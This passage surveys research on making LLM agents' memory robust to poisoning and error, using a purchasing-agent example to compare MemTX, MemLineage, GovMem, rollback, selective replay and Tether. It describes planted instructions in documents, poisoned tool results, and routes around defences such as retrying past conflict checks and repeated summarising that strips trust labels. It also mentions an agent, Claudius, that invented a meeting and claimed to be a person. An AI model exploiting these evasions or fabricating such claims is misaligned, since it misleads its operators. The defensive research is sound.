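The agent works in *transactions*, which group a set of reads and writes. When a transaction opens, MemTX takes a snapshot of the records the agent may see. Riskier transactions see only records in the more trustworthy states. The operator's software sets the level of risk, so an attacker who has manipulated the agent can't lower it. New records start as tentative, and to commit them the agent has to get them through four checks, in this order:

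1. *Evidence.* The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority of at least 0.9, as the user and highly trusted tools do.
2. *Validity.* The current time must fall within the period for which the record holds.
3. *Conflict.* MemTX compares the record with others about the same attribute of the same thing. If someone committed a rival value after the snapshot, the new record is out of date and MemTX rejects it. Otherwise the source with more authority wins. If two different sources have equal authority, the new record goes into quarantine for the user to review.
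4. *Stable dependencies.* MemTX rejects the record if anything it came from, directly or through other records, is about to be revoked.

These checks would probably have let (a), "Arden is out of stock", through on Tuesday. The laboratory would have had no reason to rate the stock tool as less than trustworthy. The reading was current, no other record conflicted with it, and nobody had withdrawn anything. The conflict check would have helped if Arden had emailed that morning to say it had plenty of stock. If MemTX had given the two sources equal authority, it would have quarantined the reading instead of letting it replace the email.

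MemTX also inspects the memory before any tool call that the agent can't undo. It blocks the call while any record is still tentative, so the agent has to commit its conclusions before acting on them. In the riskiest transactions, it requires at least one action-safe record in the snapshot. But that record can be about anything, so a confirmed note about Birch's delivery times would be enough to allow an order that rested on the bad stock reading.

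If someone later retracts a record, MemTX follows the descendants recorded for it and treats each by type. It revokes beliefs, and quarantines summaries and shared copies so that the agent can rebuild them from what is left. It logs reversible actions as needing to be undone, but someone still has to undo them. It logs irreversible actions as leaked effects. On Thursday, this would revoke (a) and (b), the standing rule to order from Birch. It would also revoke (e), the belief that Arden is ending its reagent line, even though Arden's notice still supports it. Revoked records can't be restored, so the agent would have to write (e) again from the notice.

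### Testing MemTX

Li and colleagues wrote 90 test cases. In 60, the agents face a trap, such as a polluted tool result, a late write that contradicts a correction, or another agent's unfinished note. The other 30 are controls, in which the agents should complete a legitimate task, so a system can't do well by blocking everything. A harder set of 56 cases combines several faults. The researchers ran both sets with five models and compared MemTX with eight alternatives, three of which were existing designs with one of MemTX's features added.

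| Model | 90 cases: MemTX | 90 cases: best alternative | 56 harder cases: MemTX | 56 harder cases: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

In a further test with 24 refund decisions, no agent using MemTX made an irreversible payment based on a wrong value. With GPT-5.5, the alternative that had matched MemTX on the 90 cases made such payments in a quarter of the decisions. All nine systems allowed between 91% and 98% of legitimate actions, so MemTX didn't get these results by refusing more. But Li and colleagues designed the cases around the failures MemTX is meant to prevent, so the scores show that it can prevent them, but not how often real agents encounter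 them.

They also checked that the program allows an irreversible call only when the conditions above hold, and that it leaves no recorded descendant of a retracted record active. With four records and three simultaneous transactions, they enumerated all 5,530,160 situations the program could reach in ten steps, and none broke either rule. While checking, they also found and fixed a case in which the program failed to follow a cascade.

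This guarantee covers only bookkeeping in small configurations, and it doesn't prevent several kinds of failure. In one group of the harder cases, an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every model failed all of these cases under all nine systems. GPT-5.5, for example, didn't declare where the summary came from, so MemTX had nothing to check. Retrying can also defeat the conflict check. After MemTX rejected an out-of-date record, some agents retried in a new transaction, whose snapshot already included the rival value. The record no longer counted as out of date, so MemTX judged it by its source's authority instead.

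Another gap matters more for the purchasing agent. Li and colleagues replayed the harder cases from a script, without a model, and MemTX missed six, including all four cases in which a polluted tool result led to an irreversible action before the agent had committed anything. Much the same thing happened on Tuesday. If the agent reads the stock tool and orders from Birch without first drafting a note, MemTX has no tentative record to hold back.

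The strictest setting can also hinder agents at first. When Li and colleagues applied it to every transaction in a memory with no action-safe records yet, the agents completed 13 to 17 fewer of the 56 harder cases. It made almost no difference in a memory whose records had already matured.

### Trusting a record according to where it came from

MemTX uses authority mainly to settle conflicts. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, instead use the channel through which information arrived to decide what the agent may do with it. Their system treats the user's own messages as trusted and web pages and outside documents as external. Tools whose operators have audited them fall in between. When the agent writes a new record, the system estimates how strongly each earlier record influenced it, as a weight w between 0 and 1. The new record c then takes the level of its riskiest strong parent:

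trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Higher numbers mean less trust, and the operator chooses the threshold τ. A summary of a web page stays untrusted even though the agent wrote it. The agent can still retrieve the summary and use it to answer questions, but the system blocks sensitive actions, such as payments, that depend on it.

This would help with (d), "Don't ask the user about orders under 500 euros". The note is trusted if the user said it. If the agent picked it up from a planted document, it counts as external and can't be used to justify a payment. The system doesn't have to recognise the attack in the text.

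The riskiest-parent rule helps less with accidents, because Tuesday's false reading came through a channel that everyone trusted. It also treats extra support oddly. In the arithmetic of Green and colleagues, a second source for (e) can only strengthen it. Under the riskiest-parent rule, adding Arden's notice to the tool reading can only make (e) less usable, because an outside email is less trusted than an audited tool. That makes sense for guarding against an attacker's influence on the note, but not for judging whether the note is true.

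In a scripted test with three kinds of memory poisoning, MemLineage blocked all three, while a system that checked only who had signed each record blocked one. A cruder defence that withheld all memories also blocked all three, but it stopped four harmless tasks that MemLineage allowed. Ouyang and Hou also tested a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, with a poisoned document. The model took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 runs with no defence and in none with MemLineage.

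By default, the system fails when it loses track of a record's origin, because it trusts any record that has no parent with a weight above τ. Suppose the estimated weight is 0.9 for the first step of rewriting and falls by 30% with each further step. With τ at 0.3, the untrusted label survives four steps. At the fifth, the weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, and the label disappears. An attacker could therefore benefit from repeated summarising. Operators can refuse any sensitive action based on a record with no listed parents, but in the tests this also blocked an email that the user had directly asked for.

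### Counting independent support

Another way to confirm a conclusion is to wait until several sources agree, but this only works if they are independent. Suppose a second agent repeats whatever it finds in shared memory. If the first agent has written that Arden is out of stock, the second will repeat this whether or not Arden has stock. Its statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change anyone's confidence. Asking the same model several times has a similar weakness, and can even strengthen a majority for a wrong answer.

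*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) introduces GovMem, a gate designed to discount such repetition. It gathers similar observations from several agents' logs and groups those that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event, so that each group counts once. It then looks for evidence against the claim they support and for limits on where that claim applies, before promoting the claim to long-term memory, rejecting it, or sending it to a person.

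The researchers tested GovMem on 120 possible memories from their own project, which people had labelled as safe to store or not. A simpler rule that counted sources and checked scope automatically stored 105 of them, and 37.1% of those were mistakes. GovMem automatically stored only 31, with one mistake (3.2%), but it sent 83 of the 120 to a person and stored only 44.8% of the safe ones. A rule that sent every claim with dependent sources to a person had nearly the same error rate (3.3%), while storing 88.1% of the safe ones and sending fewer than half of the candidates for review.

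A harder test used 133 candidates from the logs of outside coding agents. Two reviewers labelled each one separately and agreed on 78. Their kappa was only 0.208, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They mostly disagreed about whether to reject a doubtful candidate or review it further, and they never both called one safe. After settling their differences, they rejected 114, marked 19 for further review and judged none safe to store automatically. Eleven of the rejected candidates had passed an automatic check for verification, but the supposed verification was usually routine test output, a file listing, a failed edit or the agent's own account of its debugging. Qi and colleagues had picked these 133 because they were likely to cause trouble, so the result doesn't mean that coding agents never produce anything worth remembering.

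*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with MemTX, tests what happens after the gate's decision. In its Correlated Promotion Benchmark, six agents share a memory for six rounds, and the experimenters decide beforehand which sources copy which. A separate agent that can read only the shared memory then answers a question. The table gives the range across four model families, with 100 scenarios each. The last column covers only scenarios in which a true answer existed.

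| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Ask a model to judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Require two independent sources | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Require an authoritative type of source | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

Requiring two independent sources cut false answers, but it blocked a larger share of true claims than of false ones. Often only one source had the truth, and the rule can't distinguish a true claim from a false one when each has a single source. Holding back all claims with dependent sources, which had worked well for Qi and colleagues, did about as badly in this benchmark, where no person was available to approve the held claims.

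The rule was also easy to get around. It never admitted a false claim supported only by a word-for-word copy. When the copy was reworded, the rule often counted it as a second source, and the separate agent gave the false answer in 68% of scenarios. The source-type rule blocked both kinds of copy until the experimenters labelled the reworded one as an official register. The false answer then appeared in 70% of scenarios.

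Li and colleagues then tested the two-source rule with perfect information about which sources were copies. The rule rejected every copy, but when two independent sources agreed, it admitted the claim in 95% of scenarios where the claim was false and 90% where the claim was true. Independent sources can be wrong together, so detecting copies solves only part of the problem.

When the shared memory held one false belief and nothing to contradict it, the separate agent repeated that belief 97% to 99% of the time. When the memory also held one true belief, the agent gave only the false value in 15% of cases, though in others it gave both. A strict gate can therefore do harm by keeping out a true record that would have made the agent less likely to give only the false value.

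### Review by another party

Confirmation is also worth little when the agent that made a mistake decides what to learn from it. Suppose an airline doesn't let customers pay for booking changes with travel certificates. An agent tries it, the system refuses, and the agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order. It saves a lesson to reorder the steps and try again, which still recommends the forbidden payment. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *self-confirmation trap*, in which an agent explains away its own error and stores it as advice.

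In the Execute-Distill-Verify method, two agents running on different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons. The two agents then vote separately on each lesson, which enters memory only if both approve.

Human annotators checked lessons from a set of retail tasks for the trap, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. They found it in 5.0% of the lessons stored by this method, 22.0% of those stored by agents reflecting on their own work, and 11.0% of those from the best alternative. The annotators labeled as correct 80.0% of the lessons the third model proposed and 96.5% of those that both reviewers approved. The reviewers' vote removed 88% of the incorrect lessons and 18% of the correct ones.

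Zhu and colleagues also tested the effect of a bad lesson in memory. They took cases in which the agent had retrieved such a lesson and ran each case with the lesson left in, removed, or corrected. The error recurred in 50% of 60 runs with the bad lesson, 30% without it, and 20% with the correction.

Agents using the memory averaged an 85.1% success rate on service tasks they hadn't used to build it, compared with 81.1% for the best alternative and 76.4% with no memory. On the retail tasks, building the memory took 1.85 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as simple self-reflection.

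A reviewer might well have rejected the poor inference behind (b), but would have helped less with (a). Two agents querying the same broken tool could both see the same false reading and approve the note. The method also doesn't rerun the task to test a lesson, so reviewers can all misinterpret the same evidence in the same way. Outside review would have been more useful for Claudius's note about a meeting with Anthropic security, because another party could have asked the security team whether the meeting took place.

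### What strict checks throw away

The main objection to all these gates is that they also keep out records the agent needs. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that models had written from long conversations. The passages the models cited were not enough to support 42.5% of the memories in one dataset and 51.0% in the other. But for about 60% of these, Liu and Zhao found the missing support earlier in the conversation. A gate that checked only the cited passages would have rejected many valid memories because their citations were incomplete.

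Three models then decided which memories to admit. Of the 391 memories with settled labels, 313 had support and 78 did not. The models admitted 84% to 97% of the supported memories but also 59% to 90% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and how much of the conversation it was shown. Showing them more of the conversation led them to admit valid memories they had rejected for incomplete citations, but it also led two of the three to admit more unsupported ones.

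The explanation may lie in how memories combine facts. In one example, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had a supportive social network. The memory recorded that she was already building the academy and that her network supported the effort. Each part had some basis in the conversation, which made the unsupported combination easy to accept. But valid memories often combine facts from different places too. The purchasing agent's note (g), "Buy reagents from Birch and allow two days", depends on both (e) and Birch's email about delivery. A gate that required a single passage to support the whole note would reject it.

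Checking in more detail doesn't reliably solve this. Liu and Zhao took supported memories and asked the models to verify up to four more details, all known to be true. With four extra checks, the share of valid memories admitted fell from 93.3% to 2.6% for Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% for Llama, while Qwen's barely changed. Some loss is to be expected, because a checker that correctly approves each true detail 95% of the time, with independent errors, will approve all ten details of a true record only about 60% of the time.

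Losing a memory can matter as much as having a false one. On questions that depended on a particular memory, removing it raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 percentage points, and distorting it by 84 to 93. But an agent that notices a gap can ask someone about it, which it has no reason to do when a memory is false.

### Which of Tuesday's notes would have waited

Suppose the purchasing agent holds each new note until an independent source confirms it, but accepts the user's own instructions immediately.

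| Note | What would release it | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| (a) "Arden is out of stock" | A reply from Arden | A message to Arden, or an order placed without using the reading |
| (b) "Order from Birch from now on" | Probably nothing, since no source supports a permanent rule | The agent chooses a supplier for each order |
| (c) "Birch delivers in two days" | A parcel that arrives in two days | The agent allows extra time until then |
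| (d) "Don't ask the user about orders under 500 euros" | The user's instruction itself | None |
| (e) "Arden is ending its reagent line" | The notice and the tool reading together | None |

A second query to the stock tool wouldn't be enough to release (a), because one fault could affect both readings. The agent would release (e) on Tuesday, but only if the tool and the notice are independent. If the tool takes its information from the same announcements, they count as one source and the agent has to hold (e) back as well.

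We can estimate what holding (a) costs from the earlier prices and probabilities. If the agent acts on an "out" reading, it orders from Birch and pays the extra 20 euros. If it leaves the reading in quarantine and orders from Arden, it has a 0.81 probability of losing 50 euros to delays, which is an average loss of about 41 euros. Holding a note back without checking it therefore costs about 21 euros more on average each time the tool shows "out".

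If the agent asks Arden and gets a correct answer the same day, it pays Birch's higher price only when Arden really is out. This costs 0.81 × 20, or about 16 euros on average, which is about 4 euros less than trusting the tool. Asking would have saved more on Tuesday, when the tool was broken and the probability that Arden was out was only 0.10. The average cost would have fallen from 20 euros to 2. But nobody knew on Tuesday that the tool was broken, and always asking loses money overall if each enquiry takes more than 4 euros' worth of someone's time.

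The calculation is different for (b), because the agent would pay Birch's higher price on every order it placed under the rule. One enquiry before adopting the rule could save 20 euros on each of those orders.

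## The case for returning to the state before the episode

Holding notes back helps only if the agent does it before anyone knows of the fault. If it didn't hold them back, the simplest repair on Thursday is to roll back to the copy of the agent's memory saved on Monday night. This requires knowing when the trouble began, but not which notes came from which readings. Withdrawing notes requires a record of those links, and tests by Zhao and colleagues showed how much damage a few missing links can do.

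A rollback also removes influences that nobody recorded. The false reading might have led the agent to call Birch "reliable" in a note about something else. A list of sources wouldn't show that influence, but Monday's copy can't contain it because it was saved before the episode. With a rollback, nobody has to trust the agent to sort its own notes, which matters if its reasoning was at fault or an attacker planted instructions.

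The saved copy of the agent's state has to be complete and has to predate the corruption. *SafeHarness* (2026) includes the agent's memory in its regular snapshots, because corrupted memory would otherwise remain after everything else was restored. When it confirms an attack, it restores the most recent snapshot. That works if the attack is detected quickly, but an agent that retrieves a planted note three weeks after storing it needs a copy more than three weeks old.

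### What the purchasing agent loses

Restoring Monday's copy removes (c), (d) and (e) as well as (a) and (b). It also removes everything the agent wrote on Wednesday and Thursday, when the tool may have been working. The agent has to redo any checks it has made since Monday. If the user withdrew an old permission on Wednesday, the restored memory contains that permission again.

Order (f) still stands, but the agent no longer knows about it and may order the same supplies again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of error in tests with a simulated bank. After an agent made a transfer, the researchers restored the agent to a point before the payment. It paid again in all 10 trials, but in none of the 10 trials without a restoration. The bank checked for duplicates by reference number, but the restored agent generated a new number each time.

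The test used one model and restored it in the middle of a task, so it doesn't show how often an agent would repeat an order days later. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the restored state. If the agent tried to repeat an action, the system would return the earlier result. If the new action differed in substance, the system would block it until someone explicitly allowed a new course of action. They had not yet built this system.

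Restoring a copy of the agent saved before the episode works better than telling the agent to ignore everything that has happened since. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on small models that had already processed later parts of a conversation. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B answered 53.8% of questions correctly after restoration, but only 21.3% when it had the whole history and an instruction to answer as if the later part had never happened. Larger models might follow the instruction better.

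It was harder to identify the right version from a plain-language request, such as "undo the update about the trip". ChronoMem picked exactly the right version 20.5% of the time on one benchmark and 33.4% on the other. An operator who knows the date can select the version directly. ChronoMem drops later versions from its history after a rollback, so it would be wise to save a separate copy of the current memory before rolling back.

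### Replaying the sound part

Database administrators have long been able to recover some of what a rollback loses. According to *Database Recovery from Malicious Transactions*, the traditional method restores a sound backup and then reruns every later transaction except the malicious ones. This preserves legitimate work, but the database is unavailable in the meantime, and many of the rerun transactions had nothing to do with the attack. Ammann, Jajodia and Liu (2002) were among the researchers who reduced the work by identifying which transactions the malicious ones had affected.

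For an agent, *replay* means running earlier memory-writing steps again with the faulty input removed. If the laboratory kept Tuesday's emails and messages, the agent can start from Monday's copy and process them again without the stock readings. It can then recover (c) from Birch's email, (d) from the user's message and (e) from Arden's notice. The laboratory has to list the bad inputs, but it doesn't need to know what followed from them. Replay requires new model calls for every session since Monday.

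Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, built a system called Retro that avoids much of this repetition when repairing a Linux computer after a break-in. During normal use, Retro logs which processes read and change which files. Once an administrator has identified the attacker's initial action, Retro works as follows:

1. It replaces that action with one that does nothing, and restores the files the action changed.
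2. It finds later actions that used those files and checks whether their inputs are now different.
3. It runs an action again only if its inputs have changed or it has to rebuild a file that the action wrote.
4. It repeats the process for anything the new results affect.

Suppose an attacker, Eve, adds an account to the password file, and Alice later logs in. The login program reads that file, so a system that followed every dependency would have to repeat Alice's session. Retro repeats only the lookup of Alice's entry, finds the same result, and does not repeat the rest of the session. In one attack, this kind of check cut the number of processes, functions and files that needed repair from 724 to 7. An agent could likewise compare a corrected reading with the original and, if they match, avoid repeating anything that followed from it.

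Retro repaired the damage from all ten test attacks. Six repairs needed no help from the user, two needed the user to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed the user to redo some work by hand. Logging slowed a conference submission website by 35% and took about 4 GB of storage a day.

Replay can also change things that were fine. Replaying without Eve's account would have given Alice's account, which the administrator had created later, a different identification number, so Kim and colleagues modified the account program to try the original number first. A language model writing a note again could change far more than a number. Without the false reading, the agent might have asked Arden a question on Tuesday, and replay can't supply an answer that Arden never gave.

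### Making up for what cannot be undone

Retro can't change what users have already seen on their screens, so it emails them the differences. This is a *compensating action*, an action meant to make up for the effects of an earlier one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces the idea to *sagas*, which divide a long database transaction into smaller ones and give each an operation that reverses its effects. If one of the smaller transactions fails, the system runs the compensating operations for the completed ones in reverse order.

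*AtomicFaaS* (2026) points out that other services can see the original effects until the compensation runs, and that some effects, such as a sent email, have no compensation. *Atomix* (2026) reports tests in which sagas let unwanted emails go out under four of five kinds of failure. No unwanted emails went out when each email was held until the task committed.

Birch might accept a cancellation of order (f), but the agent needs the order number, which isn't in Monday's memory. *CoAgent* (2026) has every tool record, before it acts, the information needed to reverse the action, since the action may destroy that information. Even with the number, cancelling may not be worthwhile, because the laboratory presumably still needs the supplies and Birch charged only 20 euros more than Arden in the earlier example.

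### Uyar's selective replay

*Selective Revocation and Replay* (Uyar, 2026) applies these ideas to an agent's memory. Each stored object lists the objects that went into it. When someone flags objects as suspicious, such as a file the agent read, the system stops using every memory entry derived from them. It then replays only the affected writing steps, with the bad inputs removed. If it can't clean the inputs to a step, it restores an earlier copy of the memory and replays everything after that point.

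Uyar sketches a proof that the repaired memory is independent of the suspicious objects, given four assumptions:

- All influence from one session to another passes through stored objects.
- The lists of parents are complete.
- The suspicious objects include every compromised one.
- Replaying a step with the same inputs gives the same result.

The method requires complete lists of parents, so it loses rollback's main advantage. Falling back on a full rollback doesn't restore that advantage, because nothing alerts the system when a parent is missing. Language models also often violate the last assumption. Zheng and colleagues note that rounding differences can change a model's output even at settings meant to remove randomness. But a replay that varies would still use only clean inputs, so it is more likely to lose or reword a sound note than to bring back the bad one.

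The main experiment used eight chains of four sessions. The agent read a planted file in session one and gathered harmless information in session two. After the repair, session three tested whether the attack still worked, and session four tested what the agent remembered. Uyar ran these tests with a fixed set of rules instead of a live language model to make the results reproducible. The table covers attacks that gave explicit instructions. "Separate entries" means a memory of individual notes that the agent searches, and "rolling summary" means a single text that the agent keeps rewriting.

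| Method | Attack still works | Accuracy on remembered facts | Model calls: separate entries | Model calls: rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Yes | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the suspicious object | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Erase all memory | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Withdraw descendants without replay | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback, then replay everything later | No | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | No | 75% | 9 | 17 |

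Doing nothing also takes eight calls, so the later sessions presumably use those calls. If so, the repair itself took one call with selective replay and nine with rollback. Rollback was as safe as selective replay and preserved as much, but only because it included a replay.

Selective replay saved nothing with rolling summaries, because the system always fell back on a full rollback. Once a summary contains the planted instruction, every later summary is built from it, and there is no separate entry to remove. A purchasing agent that kept all its notes in one running summary would have the same problem.

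Uyar also ran a live test with the model Qwen2.5 14B on two of the chains, using the settings where the method had looked strongest. The attack worked in all six runs without repair and in none of the six with it, and the repaired agents answered the later questions correctly. In one chain, a planted file contained an instruction to consult a restricted document about reimbursements. The agent saved this instruction and, separately, a true fact about contractors' meal allowances. The repair withdrew four entries, replayed two writing steps and preserved the fact about allowances.

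The agent could only search and read local files, so it had no outside effects to undo, and the system knew from the start which object was suspicious. Live runs with rolling summaries were unstable. The results therefore support selective replay for separate notes when the records are complete and the suspicious object is known. They don't show how well it would work without those conditions.

### When selective replay does too little

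A larger experiment suggests that replaying only part of an episode has its own drawback. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested repairs on 150 cases in which a faulty memory had led GPT-4o to a wrong answer. They checked whether each repair corrected the answer and, when it did, repeated the last request with the repaired memory to see whether the failure returned.

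| Repair | Answer corrected | Failure returned | Harmless memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Selective replay | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Replay nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

Replaying nearly everything made the repair last much better than selective replay did, but it cost about four times as much. Most of the failures that returned after selective replay involved stale records left behind by a failed deletion or update. The experiment is weaker evidence about long cascades, because 141 of the 143 derived memories the system examined still had other support.

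Measurements like these are rare. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's state, and that none of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded, how much it lost or what resources it required.

### Learning from a failed episode

Rollback can also discard what an agent learned from a failure. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of such lessons. After failing a task, the agent in the paper reviews what it did and writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour. It uses these to train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged model, and loads the adapter when retrying that task or a similar one.

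On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, the method raised the success rate from 38.8% to 55.8%. Some of that gain came from more attempts, since allowing three attempts without any lesson added 10.9 points. Kansal and colleagues also tested agents three times on each of 185 earlier mistakes. Agents with saved lessons succeeded all three times on 18.9% of them, compared with 9.7% for agents that simply retried. Lessons kept as text in the model's context did worse on GAIA than lessons stored in adapters. An operator can remove one adapter without touching the others, whereas undoing changes to the model's main weights is harder.

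These lessons came from failures that a grader, a user or the agent itself had detected. On Tuesday nobody knew that anything had failed, so a lesson written that day might have been "try Birch first". On Thursday the agent can write a better one, such as "confirm with the supplier before adopting a standing rule". To do this, it needs to know what went wrong, but it doesn't need to keep believing that Arden was out of stock.

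A laboratory that restores Monday's copy should therefore add a new record of the incident. Otherwise the agent won't know about Thursday's fault report and will trust the tool as much as before. The record should include the name of the tool, the dates of the fault and the restored copy, and the number of the outstanding order with Birch. The laboratory can keep the old notes in an archive that the agent doesn't search, in case the engineers later find that they had the wrong day for the fault.

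Claudius mixed up these two kinds of record in its note about its invented meeting with Anthropic security. A useful entry would have recorded that Claudius claimed to be a person on 31 March and 1 April, and that nobody knew why. Someone other than Claudius should have written it from the logs.

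## Can an agent record what its conclusions rest on?

To withdraw notes selectively, an agent needs a record of what each note rested on. Truth maintenance systems and MemoRepair assume this record exists. In practice, a language model would usually have to write it from conversations in which people rarely say what depends on what.

Once the record exists, working out what to withdraw is fairly easy. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over long contexts, includes a task in which an agent must identify which conclusions fail when a fact turns out to be invalid and which still have other support. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, gave a program the true dependencies for 64 scenarios from RECON's case files. The program found exactly the right conclusions in all 64 when it followed the links all the way, but in only 13 when it followed just the direct links. GPT-4o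 also got all 64 right when it saw only the relevant chain. Whether an agent can build a complete enough record is still an open question.

### Tether

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that publishes software for a user. The agent should publish only what passes verification, but checking takes effort, so it remembers earlier results. In the paper's example, the library grouse v2 uses a model signed with the key onyx v4. In session 1 the agent checks the library, the model and the key, and all three pass. In session 23 the user mentions that the key has been revoked. In session 29 the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2. The agent has a record that grouse passed, but onyx appears in neither that record nor the request.

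Unlike Tuesday's stock reading, the record about grouse was true when the agent wrote it. But the agent has the same problem of connecting a report about one thing to a note about another. The rule for whether a version v passes at time t is:

pass_t(v) = own_t(v) ∧ ⋀ pass_t(u), for every u that v directly rests on

Here own_t(v) means that nothing has gone wrong with v itself, and ∧ means "and". Once the key fails, so do the model and the library.

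An agent normally reads only the few records that a search returns. Suppose two memories are identical except that one of them also records the key's revocation. If a search for grouse returns the same ten records from both, and none of them mentions onyx, the agent will make the same decision in both cases. Whether it publishes or refuses, it will be wrong in one of them. A more capable model would do no better, because it would be reading the same text. The agent can only check grouse again, which is the work that memory was supposed to save.

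Wang and colleagues' system, Tether, therefore does part of the work outside the window:

1. When the agent records a verdict, the model that writes its memory also lists the exact versions the verdict rests on. The evidence for this is usually in front of it at that moment.
2. When the agent later reads its memory, a program follows these links through the whole store.
3. If anything behind a passing verdict has failed or become unsettled, the program shows that verdict as unsettled. As a precaution, it does the same if the store mentions a newer version of something the verdict rests on.
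4. The agent checks the unsettled objects again and relies on its memory for the rest.

The program repeats step 3 at every reading and leaves the stored verdicts alone.

Tether's formula treats every support as necessary. That is right for software, where one bad component makes the whole library bad, but wrong for note (e), that Arden is ending its reagent line, because either the stock tool or Arden's notice would be enough to support it. Tether would mark (e) as unsettled after Thursday's report, and the agent would have to confirm it again.

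### The FALLOUT benchmark

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, which generates long simulated histories about software, research and manufacturing. A model plays the user without knowing what the experiment is about. Each failure comes at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermines, and the failure report identifies only the object that failed. The researchers recorded each history once and built every memory from the same conversations. The agent then had to decide whether to publish each of 2,903 objects, and was told to check only what its memory didn't settle.

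The last column of the table covers all 2,903 objects, and the other columns cover only the 1,364 that depended on something that had failed. "Fact memory" holds the same kinds of records as Tether but without the links.

| Memory | Failing objects published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None (check everything) | 0% | 1.00 |
| Fact memory | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
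| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Fact memory, flushed after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

The agent with fact memory made most of its mistakes in the situation the argument describes. When it saw a stale pass, had no record of the failure in its window and decided without checking, it published 645 of 657 objects. It also published 199 of 318 when its window did mention the failure, so it often missed the connection. Even when the agent and the model writing its memory were both shown the whole store, the agent still published 25% of the failing objects.

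A-Mem and Graphiti look fairly safe in the table, but mainly because the agent kept rechecking objects instead of relying on them. Graphiti's results also show that waiting for a contradiction can leave invalid facts in place. Each Graphiti fact links two things, but "the key was revoked" mentions only one, and 56 of 240 revocations produced no fact about the revoked object. Even for objects that had themselves failed, Graphiti invalidated only 90 of 184 earlier facts saying that they passed.

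Flushing is the strongest alternative to Tether. It marks every earlier verdict as unsettled after any failure, so it needs no record of dependencies. In this test, it was as safe as Tether but used 32% more checks. The gap would probably be wider in ordinary use, because most of FALLOUT's objects had either failed or depended on something that had. After a failure, the agent rechecked about 15% of unaffected objects with Tether and 99% with flushing. If only one object in twenty were affected, Tether would need roughly 0.19 checks per object at these rates, and flushing 0.99.

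### When links are missing

In the main test, the user always stated a dependency in the same message that asked for the check. Because real conversations are less orderly, Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller version with 20 histories, in which the user could mention the dependency in a different session.

| When the user stated the dependency | Links recorded | Failing objects published: Tether | A-Mem | Graphiti |
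|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the check | 100% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% | 1.9% | 2.9% |

Tether still did much better than fact memory. When the agent used fact memory, it published about 60% at every timing. But once the user split the information up, Tether was less safe than A-Mem and Graphiti. The agent checked more than 90% of the objects when it used either of those. With flushing, the agent let no failing object through, but it made 0.85 checks per object, compared with 0.60 with Tether.

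Nearly all of Tether's mistakes came from missing links. The agent published 1 failing object out of 370 when the chain behind the object was complete, and 40 out of 81 when a link was missing. When the user stated a dependency before the model stored the verdict, the model recorded all 274 links it could see in its window and none of the 52 it couldn't. When the user stated the dependency afterwards, the model had to edit the stored verdict. It did so for 162 of the 236 links where that verdict was in view, and often saved the dependency as a separate fact instead. The model was prompted to update a record when the record's standing changed, which a new dependency doesn't do, so better instructions might recover some of the missing links.

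The main experiment used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna to write the memory. With a weaker writer, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the agent published 30% of the failing objects when it used Tether and 78% when it used fact memory. About half of the 411 mistakes with Tether involved a missing link. In the rest, the links were complete but Qwen had not recorded the failure. Qwen missed 22% of the failures that the user mentioned in passing, compared with 1.7% for gpt-6-luna. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recorded 99.5% of the links, and with it as the writer, the agent using Tether published 0.6% of the failing objects.

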